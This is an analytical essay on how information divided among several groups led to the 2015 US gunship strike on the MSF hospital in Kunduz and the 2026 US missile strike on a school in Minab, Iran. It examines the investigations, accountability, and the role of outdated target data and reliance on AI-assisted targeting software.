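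Accountability is also part of the structure. Suppose that in the volunteer's dilemma, everyone pays a penalty equal to the benefit they lose if nobody acts. With five people, the chance that nobody acts again falls from 13% to about 6%. But a penalty doesn't have this effect on people who never noticed the danger, and fear of one can distort what people tell an inquiry. It may have shaped what the F-15 pilots told investigators, who could have checked their account against the cockpit tape if either man had turned his on.

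## 2015: a gunship attacks the hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital and counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. Unlike the F-15 pilots of 1994, who saw their targets for a few seconds, the gunship's crew watched the hospital for more than an hour and kept asking whether it was the right building. According to the official investigation, neither the crew nor the American troops they were supporting knew it was a hospital, although its coordinates were in a US military database.

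Major General William Hickman led that investigation for the Army, with two other generals from outside Afghanistan. They interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, much of it classified. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees American forces in the region, released an edited version of their report in April 2016. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the main findings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides, retells the night from the position of each group involved.

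The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September, and a small US special forces team went in with Afghan units to retake it. The Americans had only just met these Afghan troops, who had recently been defeated and were reluctant to fight. The Afghan units answered to different ministries and, according to The Intercept's *Death from the Sky*, had not worked together before. By the night of 2 October the Americans had been fighting for four days with very little sleep, and they were short of ammunition and batteries. Meetings with senior officers had left them believing that they must not fail.

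The Afghans' next objective was what they believed was a Taliban command post in a compound of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence agency. An earlier inquiry, described in PBS's *Some in military suspended for deadly Afghan hospital attack*, found that the Afghans had told the US special forces commander about the raid several hours beforehand. He agreed to have an aircraft ready to support them. He stayed at a government compound about 400 metres from the target, where he could see neither the NDS building nor the hospital.

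### Who held what

Five groups held parts of the information needed to tell the two buildings apart.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan assault force | Knowledge of the intended target | According to an Afghan air liaison officer, any briefing on a no-strike list for the mission |
| US ground force commander and his air controller | The target's correct coordinates, the Afghans' description of it, and radio contact with the gunship | A view of either building, and a working video receiver |
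| AC-130 crew | A view of the hospital | The no-strike list, and the knowledge that the controller could not see the target |
| Special operations headquarters at Bagram air base | The no-strike list and, from 2:07, the coordinates at which the crew was aiming | Video from the gunship |
| Offices to which MSF had written | The hospital's coordinates and purpose | Knowledge of the planned strike |

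A no-strike list is a database of hospitals, schools, embassies and other places that forces are normally forbidden to attack. It doesn't stop a weapon from firing, so somebody who has both the list and the target's coordinates must compare them. Even a listed hospital can lose its protection under the law of war if fighters use it to attack their enemy, but normally only after a warning. Treating wounded fighters doesn't remove that protection, so the 20 or so Taliban among the hospital's 105 patients made no difference to its status.

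MSF had worked hard to get the hospital on that list. As the city fell, Guilhem Molinie, the head of MSF in Afghanistan, sent its coordinates to the US Embassy, USAID, five Afghan government bodies and the United Nations. The UN forwarded them to the deputy commander of NATO's mission in the north and to the Afghan general responsible for the region. A colleague of Molinie's sent them to an adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. CENTCOM confirmed that the coordinates were correct and properly entered in the database.

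Molinie tried without success to reach one important recipient, the US counterterrorism mission Freedom's Sentinel, and assumed that he had done enough. It was one of two overlapping commands running the war. The other was Resolute Support, the NATO mission to train and advise Afghan forces. The commands' spokesman conceded to The Intercept that it was not always clear under what authority an action was taken, and said this was also true of Kunduz.

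Molinie did have a contact in the 3rd Special Forces Group, the parent unit of the American team, and emailed him on the afternoon before the attack with "Questions in case things go bad". The Joint Chiefs' adviser had asked MSF whether the Taliban had overrun the hospital, and MSF had said no. That answer apparently never reached the special forces. The Associated Press later reported that a senior officer in the Special Forces group wrote on 2 October that the Taliban controlled the hospital and that he planned to clear it in the coming days.

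According to the U.S. Department of Defense slides, however, the ground force did not know of any MSF facility in Kunduz. This is hard to reconcile with the officer's report, unless he was not with the team in the city or had not told them about the hospital. Whether or not the team knew that Kunduz had a hospital, the investigators concluded that nobody directing or carrying out the attack knew the gunship was aiming at it.

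### From take-off to the wrong building

An AC-130 is a transport aircraft with guns that fire from its left side. It circles its target while crew members watch through cameras and other sensors. A joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who travels with ground troops, normally tells the crew what to hit.

That night the crew took off about an hour early because they believed troops on the ground were under fire. They skipped the usual briefing and left with a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates, but without the no-strike list. Leaving early like this was not unusual, because headquarters could send the rest of the information during the flight.

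Then the aircraft's satellite data link failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange email and text messages with headquarters. They still had voice radio, and according to the slides, they could have asked for more information on the way. Nobody seems to have treated the missing list as something the crew needed before firing.

Over Kunduz, the crew concluded that someone had fired a portable anti-aircraft missile at them, and they moved their orbit several miles away. From there, the sensors could not locate the target accurately. The line of sight from an aircraft to a distant point on the ground is shallow, so a small error in aim becomes a large error on the ground. At 7,000 feet, for example, aiming a third of a degree too high overshoots a target 3 kilometres away by about 40 metres, and a target 10 kilometres away by almost 300 metres.

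The crew entered the correct coordinates for the NDS compound, but the sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew asked the controller for a physical description of the compound, which he got from the Afghans and passed on. They then chose the closest large building that fitted the description, which was the hospital. According to the slides, the description could have fitted many buildings in Kunduz.

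The crew then had a chance to find the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led its sensors to the real NDS compound, according to *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015). General John Campbell, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan and had ordered the inquiry, said that the crew had by then become fixated on the description and no longer relied on the coordinates. According to CENTCOM, the crew spoke to the ground commander and the controller, then turned their weapons back to the building they had viewed first.

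"Fixated" makes the crew's behavior seem less reasonable than it was. The crew had some reason to distrust the coordinates, which had already led them to an empty field. They also thought the description came from a man who was looking at the building, which would have made it good evidence. In fact, he could see no more of the target than the headquarters could.

### What "affirm" confirmed

The crew watched the hospital for over an hour and saw several people walking about, none of whom seemed armed. They asked the controller to verify the target and explain what the ground force intended, but he answered only "affirmative". When they asked which buildings to hit and what to do about the people, he told them to attack a T-shaped building and any "squirters", military slang for people running away from a strike. They asked for verification again, and he answered "affirm" and authorised them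 to fire. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes the crew as disbelieving and their commander as finally relenting.

Each answer was probably honest. The controller was confirming that the Afghans wanted help against the building they had described, but the crew thought he was confirming that it was the building below them. In 1994 an F-15 pilot's "tally two" had also confirmed less than his partner thought. Asking again could not expose the misunderstanding because every answer depended on the same second-hand description, which gave the repeated checks a common-mode error.

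A different kind of question might have exposed the mistake. If the crew had asked the controller whether he could see the target, they would have learned that he couldn't. They could also have radioed the building's coordinates to headquarters and asked somebody to look them up. Either check would have taken a few minutes at most, and the crew had more than an hour.

The controller had also lost an independent check because his receiver for the gunship's video was not working. He could have passed the image to the Afghans, who knew the NDS compound. Without it, he could not know that the crew and the Afghans meant different buildings. He did know that he was describing a place he could not see, but he never told the crew.

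The attack would still have been a mistake if the crew had hit the intended building, the NDS office. Campbell reported that the ground force commander had no authority to order it, because his troops did not need it for their own protection. The crew had also seen no hostile act that could have justified it. A security analyst told The Intercept that an attack on the NDS office would have killed civilians too, because the office was in a residential neighbourhood.

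### One minute at Bagram

At 2:07 the crew radioed the headquarters at Bagram that they were about to fire and gave the coordinates of the building they were targeting, which were those of the hospital. The headquarters knew where the hospital was and could consult the no-strike list. For the first time that night, the target's position and the list were available in the same place. According to Campbell, nobody there realised that the target's coordinates matched the hospital's on the list.

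Accounts differ on whether anybody answered the crew. Hickman's investigation found that nobody acknowledged the coordinates. According to the U.S. Department of Defense slides, headquarters acknowledged a satellite radio call that the gunship was "going hot", or about to shoot. Both accounts may be true if someone replied to the warning but not to the coordinates. In that case, headquarters treated the call as an update, while the crew could have taken the reply, or the lack of any objection, as approval.

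The headquarters also wrongly believed that American troops needed immediate protection. If they had, delaying the gunship could have led to deaths. Because the video link had failed, staff could not see that the compound was large and quiet, with no firefight. But they had more than one minute to check the coordinates, which were just as useful after the shooting began. Comparing them at 2:10 would have prevented most of the half hour of firing that followed.

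It is less clear whose job it was to make that comparison. The training slides leave the class to discuss who is responsible for spreading knowledge of the no-strike list, how far the headquarters should answer for air strikes, and who must positively identify a target. If the Pentagon could not give a plain answer in its own teaching material after a 3,000-page investigation, the people on duty in October 2015 may well have disagreed about it. The headquarters was the natural place to make the comparison, since it had the list and a radio link to the aircraft, but its staff seem to have mainly watched a mission they thought was going well.

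### Thirty minutes of firing

Starting at 2:08, the crew fired 211 shells in 30 minutes. They first hit the T-shaped main building, which contained the intensive care unit, the emergency room and the operating theatres, and then fired at people running from it. The ground force assumed that the gunship was hitting the NDS compound and waited for a report on the damage.

At 2:09 the man in charge of the hospital woke Molinie in Kabul with a phone call and told him the hospital was on fire. A few minutes later Molinie learned that the attack was coming from the air. He called his contact in the special forces' operations department, who said he knew of no air strikes in the area. He then called the UN, whose NATO contacts said the same about Resolute Support. Molinie concluded that the Afghan military must be responsible and called the deputy interior minister and a commander at the defence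 ministry.

By CENTCOM's timeline, MSF's first warning reached American officials at about 2:19, and the firing stopped at about 2:38. The officials did not know at first who was firing at the hospital. The message passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood that it was his own gunship. Roughly 19 of the 30 minutes of firing therefore came after the first warning.

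According to the slides, headquarters had to verify and confirm such a report, which took around 20 minutes. But another slide shows headquarters contacting the ground force at about 2:28, 20 minutes into the firing. If that is right, headquarters took about eight minutes to ask the right person, and the firing went on for another ten. The investigation described the steps that several people took in this period as "inadequate".

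The order of these steps mattered more than their speed. The headquarters set out to confirm that the gunship was hitting a hospital before telling it to stop, when it could have told the crew to hold fire while it checked. The gunship had already circled for over an hour and could have resumed firing a few minutes later. A false alarm would have done little harm unless troops were in danger from that building, and one question to the ground commander could have settled that. The headquarters also sent its warning through the ground force, although it seems to have had a direct channel to the crew, who had reached it by radio just before firing.

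Campbell said that the headquarters and the ground commander realised their mistake at 2:37, and that the gunship had already stopped firing by then. CENTCOM, however, wrote five months later that the ground commander halted the strike, and the slides show the controller calling a ceasefire. If Campbell was right, the failure was worse, because the crew finished the attack and the warning did not shorten it. After the report came out, Doctors Without Borders asked the US military why nobody had called off the attack before the aircraft completed its mission.

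MSF also disputed the length of the attack, which its own review put at about an hour. At 2:53 Molinie wrote in his log, "Plane still around. Just bombed again." He was in Kabul, though, and depended on what people told him by phone. Bombs also hit a private house and a tea factory in Kunduz that night, so frightened staff may have heard another attack. The log does not prove that the gunship fired for longer than the Americans admitted, but it is a reason to make the aircraft's firing record public.

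The Afghan assault force might also have given a warning, since it was approaching the NDS compound and could perhaps have noticed that the compound was not being hit. MSF asked how many such warnings the Afghans had given the US commander or his controller. According to the slides, the gunship received no reports from the ground while it was firing. That does not answer MSF's question, because a warning could have reached the ground force without reaching the aircraft.

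The evidence on the first of the three questions is very strong. The information that would have saved the hospital was in the right database and at the right headquarters. The evidence on the second is weaker because it was unclear who was responsible for comparing targets with the list. But after 2:19, stopping the attack no longer depended on finding that information or on who was responsible for the list. Several officers knew that a hospital was under attack, and at least some of them could reach the people who could stop it.

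### How the approving commander narrowed the inquiry

American officials gave several accounts of the attack in the first days after it. They first suggested that the hospital might have suffered collateral damage from a strike nearby. Campbell then said that US troops had been under fire, and later that Afghan troops had been under fire and had asked for the strike. These changes gave MSF a reason to ask for an outside investigation, though they do not show bad faith, since early reports from a battle are often wrong.

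The United States refused to take part in an independent investigation. A former adviser to the Afghan government told The Intercept that President Ashraf Ghani had been sympathetic to the idea, and that American officials made clear Afghanistan could lose their support. An Afghan commission on the fall of Kunduz left the hospital out of its inquiry. A joint NATO and Afghan team examined the attack, but its task was to establish facts, not to assign blame. That left Hickman's investigation, which Campbell had ordered and had to approve.

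Campbell approved the report on 21 November 2015, but in his approval memo he disapproved most of its general findings as unrelated to the proximate cause of the attack. In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for someone to be held responsible for it. This test helps in deciding whom to punish for firing at the wrong building, but it is a poor way to decide what to change, because a condition can make many errors more likely without causing any particular one.

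Campbell found that the ground force commander had exceeded his authority. The training slides include the question of what authority the ground force could reasonably have thought it had after a video conference with senior officers. The slides also report that many deploying units wanted simpler rules and guidance, but describe the complexity of that guidance as "not causal to the Kunduz incident". If a tired commander misjudged his authority under rules that even the command's spokesman found unclear, the rules were surely part of the explanation.

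Campbell was also judging conditions he had helped to create. Before flying to Washington that week, he had delegated the authority for air strikes to a subordinate. An Afghan air force general said that within a day of the city's fall Campbell had also authorised ground commanders to use AC-130s. Campbell defended delegation in general, saying that troops under attack would be dead before a request for help reached him if it had to pass through one superior after another. That is a fair argument for letting a ground commander call for help quickly, but it does not apply to attacking a quiet building after an hour of watching it.

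Hickman's team did identify errors at several levels, and it named 16 people, including a general, whose conduct deserved further review. But the short official account mainly describes faulty equipment and misjudgements by the crew and the ground force.

### Discipline and the war-crime dispute

Campbell dealt with the 12 of the 16 who were still in Afghanistan. He suspended some, removed one officer from command and sent five people out of the country. Others received reprimands, formal counselling or retraining. He referred five cases, including that of the officer he had removed, to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. Votel issued reprimands and admonishments and ordered boards to decide whether three of the crew should keep their flying certification. The Army's special operations commander reprimanded the last of the five. Nobody was court-martialled. CENTCOM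 pointed out that a reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion.

MSF asked how this could be enough after 42 deaths in a protected hospital. The Pentagon accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but argued that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians or protected buildings (CENTCOM, 2016). It considered the attack an accident because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. MSF had called the attack a war crime from the beginning, and Texas Public Radio (2016) presents intent as the point on which the two sides differed.

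Some lawyers consider the Pentagon's test too narrow because a person can also commit a war crime recklessly, by knowing that there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and going ahead anyway. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the trial of General Stanislav Galić for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, that a "wilful" attack could include a reckless one but not a merely negligent one. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which Afghanistan had joined, however, generally requires intent and knowledge, and judges there have read this as excluding recklessness.

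If the broader test applies, the evidence about the crew is mixed. They had seen unarmed people, had received no clear description and had watched the sensors move to a different building, so they evidently understood that they might have the wrong target. But they repeatedly asked for confirmation from the person whose job was to know, so they were hardly indifferent to the risk. The case against the ground force looks stronger. The controller and his commander knew that they could not see the target, yet they gave the crew unqualified confirmation. Whether this was reckless depends on whether they realised that the crew might be looking at a different building, which the published account does not establish.

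Distributed command makes recklessness especially hard to prove, because a court has to find one person who was aware of the danger and disregarded it. In Kunduz the crew knew that the building looked wrong, the controller knew that he could not see it, and headquarters had the no-strike list. Someone who had all three pieces of information and still ordered the attack would plainly have been reckless, but there may be nobody who meets the test when the information is divided among several people.

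The dispute over war crimes also distracts from the simpler question of why nobody was tried for negligence. American military law can punish negligence, as the homicide charge against one of the F-15 pilots had shown, so prosecutors did not need to prove that anybody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF asked whether the United States considered its forces negligent and, if not, why. CENTCOM replied that senior commanders had considered the lack of intent and mitigating factors such as the equipment failures, and judged administrative measures appropriate. Those reasons explain why the commanders were lenient, but not why they thought a trial was unwarranted.

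Some also suspected that the attack was not entirely a mistake. Afghan officials said immediately afterwards that the Taliban had been using the hospital as a base. The national security adviser was "100 percent convinced" of it, and more than 20 officials and members of the security forces told The Intercept that fighters had attacked from inside. MSF denied this. A neighbour had seen Taliban fighters enter the NDS office but never the hospital, and a gatekeeper across the street had seen them bring in their wounded but had seen no armed men enter. Molinie said such statements by Afghan officials made it hard for him to accept that the attack was purely an error.

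If the Afghans had wanted the Americans to destroy the hospital, though, they could have provided its coordinates. The controller gave the crew the coordinates of the NDS compound, and at one point those coordinates led the sensors to it. This is the best evidence that the Afghans meant what they said. Their hostility toward MSF may still have mattered, since troops who thought the hospital was a Taliban base had little reason to remind the Americans that it was nearby.

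### What changed afterwards

Campbell made several changes within weeks. By the end of November 2015, more than 9,000 people had taken extra training on the rules of engagement and on who could authorise an attack. He ordered a review of targeting, issued a new tactical directive and had staff verify the coordinates of MSF hospitals and similar places. Aircraft now took off with the no-strike list already in their systems, so crews would still have it if the data link failed. MSF received direct contact details for the US command centre. The Americans also paid condolence money to more than 170 people and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

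Loading the list before take-off was the most useful of these measures because it let the crew check a target without anyone's help. The crew had the hospital's coordinates when they fired, so a check against a list on board would probably have stopped them. Someone would still have had to make the check, so software that did it automatically would have been safer. The direct line for MSF shortened one part of the relay. But CENTCOM's public list of changes doesn't include a rule that a headquarters must order a pause as soon as it hears a credible report of an attack on a hospital. Judging by the 19 minutes after MSF's call, that was the change most clearly needed. Such a rule may exist in the new directives, which are classified.

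There is little evidence about how well the changes worked. A NATO official told The Intercept that the no-strike list had become part of the rules of engagement, but the Afghan air liaison officer and others who had helped coordinate strikes said they had noticed no difference. Perhaps the change reached American crews and headquarters but not the Afghans who proposed the targets, even though the error in Kunduz had arisen between those groups.

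Most of the measures were also orders that one commander gave for one war. Troops who had taken the training went home at the end of their tours, and the command that issued the directives closed when American forces left Afghanistan in 2021. On 29 August of that year, in one of the last strikes of the war, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law and blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike. The Pentagon then created permanent posts for reducing civilian harm but later cut many of them.

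## 2026: missiles strike a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school was on the American target list, whereas the hospital in Kunduz had been on the no-strike list. An intelligence analyst had already noticed years earlier that the school building was no longer military.

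No official account of the strike is public, so most of what is known about the American side comes from journalists' anonymous sources. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg had learned that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

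### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post, for *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, that he had reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

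The missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires and neither Iran nor Israel has. Bloomberg counted two that hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish the number but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A cruise missile has no crew to look at the building and question the order, as the gunship's crew did over Kunduz, so any check had to come earlier.

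Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's final figure, reported by Crust News, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media give 168, but reports differ on whether that includes everyone killed or only the children, with another 14 adults dead. That confusion may explain some of the higher totals. The prosecutor and Airwars agree closely and both say who the victims were, so 156 to 168 is the best-supported range. Early reports often said the school was for girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

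### A school in the pictures, a base in the database

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. The site changed over several years, but the American target entry did not reflect the changes.

| Date | At the site | In US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is still part of the base | The compound is listed as military |
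| 2015–16 | A wall and separate entrances cut the building off from the base | No known update to the target entry |
| 2017–18 | A play area, a football pitch and painted walls appear in satellite images | No known update |
| 2019 | No reported change | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the target database |
| February 2026 | Missiles destroy the school | Officers have built the coordinates from the old entry |

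The Los Angeles Times traced the analyst's note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the newspaper's findings. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, the authoritative database from which the military develops targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When an analyst noticed a change on the ground, somebody therefore still had to enter it in the right database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

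An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019, but that the people developing targets did not know this. The CIA analyst who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 telephoned a NATO officer because he knew a strike was coming, but nothing published suggests that the analyst in the Minab case knew of any plan to attack the school.

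Old pictures can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed the painted walls, the pitch and playground markings. Unless the military's picture was much poorer, anyone examining it without the label would have had good reason to suspect a school. The planners either never looked closely at the picture or trusted the label over it.

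The decisive fact was in one analyst's note inside the organisation, but they could also have found the school without secret intelligence. It appeared in Iranian business listings and had a website. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, Ali and Stewart (2026) report finding archived copies of the site.

The entry may have contained a further error. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot among the targets in the area. These descriptions differ from each other and neither matches a school, and only the entry itself could show which is right.

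### Who was supposed to check

Every entry in the target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. Ten days after the strike, a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that this entry probably belonged either to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, or to the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, but could not say for certain which.

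According to The New York Times, the DIA passed the entry to Central Command with the school building coded as a military target, and officers at Central Command created the coordinates from it. The same officers were responsible for checking the DIA's information. If the information was old, intelligence officers were expected to update it with pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Officials said that people sometimes skip this check in fast-moving operations.

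Other people review targets as well:

- Military lawyers examine a proposed target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.
- In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
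- Commanders can order "target vetting", which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. It is optional.

Some of these checks start from the same entry, so a wrong entry defeats them all, which makes it a common-mode error. For example, a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will consider whether the military may attack a naval facility, and will conclude that it may. Comparing images or vetting the intelligence could have caught the error, because both bring in information from outside the entry. It is not publicly known whether anyone did either. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

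Central Command also had a civilian-harm team, but Hegseth's staff cuts had reduced it from ten people to one. According to Air Force Times, Bloomberg reported this figure, as Politico had earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that the command restored only a handful of positions during the war. Across the Pentagon, the cuts removed about 90% of civilian-harm staff, leaving fewer than 20. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

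Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. People there already knew the lists were out of date. After Kunduz, commanders had made sure aircraft took off with the list on board, but carrying the list helps only if it is current.

A full team might not have saved the school. The Pentagon created the centre in late 2022, and the school's entry remained wrong through the years when the centre still had its staff. A team of ten could certainly have reviewed more targets, but the best argument for the team is that its civilian-harm specialists would have started by asking who was inside the building, rather than what military value it had, as a targeting officer would.

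Central Command also used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and helps prepare target lists. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with a single display. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, which could scan and summarise documents.

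Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. The single display may have encouraged this, because missing information is less obvious on one screen than when an officer has to consult eight systems and knows that each is incomplete.

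### A thousand targets in 24 hours

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Decoder gives a similar number, but for targets the software suggested rather than targets struck. By 8 April the White House was counting more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's rate was therefore roughly three times the campaign average.

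Officers had more than 86 seconds to consider each building, because Israel and the United States had already spent what the Israeli military called "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists. The missiles reached Minab within about two hours of the first bombs, so someone had very probably approved the target before the war began. The time pressure came during planning. According to Bloomberg, an order for an extensive assault at the end of February left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, and they used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours. The Washington Post reports that planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, though its source did not know whether the school was among them.

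Suppose, for illustration, that checking an entry against a recent picture and a public map takes 20 minutes. A thousand entries would then take about 333 hours, which is a little over four working days for ten people or more than eight weeks for one. Some sites would need far longer, but the estimate suggests that a small team could have done a basic check of the first day's targets. The planners could have begun with the oldest entries.

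The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide about an aircraft that was flying toward him. The United States had no such deadline for striking the school in Minab, because the building was stationary and the United States chose the day the war began. Commanders may have had reasons to strike quickly, such as surprise, but they could have waited until the second day to strike this building without losing those advantages.

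### Three explanations and what each implies

According to nearly all the accounts, the target information was out of date, but they differ on why nobody corrected it in time and whether AI had any part in that.

The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March described a record-keeping failure. They said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake in war. The newspaper compared it with the 1999 Belgrade bombing. Military planners had assumed then that the CIA had verified the site, and the CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, since an internet search could have found the school.

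On this view, the people who maintained the entry and the people who used it each had part of the job of assessing the whole, and each group could assume that the other had checked. The main remedy would be to connect the databases and give every entry a named owner. The explanation is convincing about where the error came from, but weaker on why nobody caught it before the launch. The officials acknowledged that they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

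Six months later Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Headlines saying that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike overstated this finding. The investigators do not appear to have concluded that Maven discovered the school and proposed it as a new target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Klare, however, describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts can be true if the software drew up its list from old entries. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had asked Hegseth whether Maven identified the school and whether a human verified it, but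 no answer to either question is public.

Software can contribute to an accident without choosing the target. It can make an old entry look current by displaying it beside fresh data, or let staff work so fast that they skip a check they used to make. Albergotti's argument is compatible with this. A language model could have found the school's website if told to look, but the staff seem to have assumed that the software was already looking for problems of this kind. If Bloomberg's sources are right, "no one was assessing the whole" fairly describes that part of the process, because no person or program had been assigned to do so.

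CNN's sources hold senior commanders responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that repeatedly prompted users to verify the information again.

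If this is accurate, commanders with the authority to remove or postpone a target were in a position to assess the whole situation and decided not to. They did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that the information about it might be wrong, which was enough reason to order a new image. The Airborne Command Element in 1994 was in a similar position, but he had only minutes to react, while the commanders in 2026 had days or weeks.

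CNN's sources did not say how many entries carried warnings, or whether the commanders dismissed the warnings one by one or approved the entire list with a general instruction to proceed. Both facts affect how serious the decision was. Warnings on a few dozen entries would have been easy to act on, but when half of all entries carry one, a commander learns little from any single warning and people soon learn to click past them.

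CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. The target-development platform reportedly displayed warnings about old data, yet staff said they had expected Maven to flag it and it had not. The warnings may have been in the older databases and disappeared when Maven imported the entries, which would be another case of a caveat lost in a hand-off. Or the people who saw the warnings may not have been the people who relied on Maven. Some of the staff, who had reason to fear blame, may also have found it easier to say that the software had failed to warn them. The investigators could settle this with a record of which warnings appeared for this entry, on whose screens, and who dismissed them.

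Until such a record is public, the most plausible account combines the three explanations. Poor record-keeping explains why the entry was wrong, and the pace, the staff cuts and the trust in Maven help explain why fewer people looked for mistakes. If CNN's sources are right, commanders then removed one of the last safeguards. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits a combination better than a single cause. The claim about the commanders matters most for judging responsibility, but it comes from a few anonymous people whose own agencies may be at fault.

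### An investigation that few people could read

Within a week, according to Cohen, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to an American strike on the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official said that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace this stage. That is reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the faulty entry and would have been reviewing its own work. But CNN's other sources said both inquiries could have gone ahead at the same time.

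The general submitted a report in April to Central Command, whose own officers had built the coordinates and approved the targets. Central Command was still holding the report in July. Campbell had similarly been responsible for approving the Kunduz investigation, though the public received an edited version within seven months. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, calling the inquiry "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The base might explain why targets were nearby, but not why officers chose coordinates on the school itself.

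Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what its investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Those commanders could have used the information to look for other entries with the same fault. This secrecy repeated a problem from the accident itself, in which one analyst's knowledge never reached the planners.

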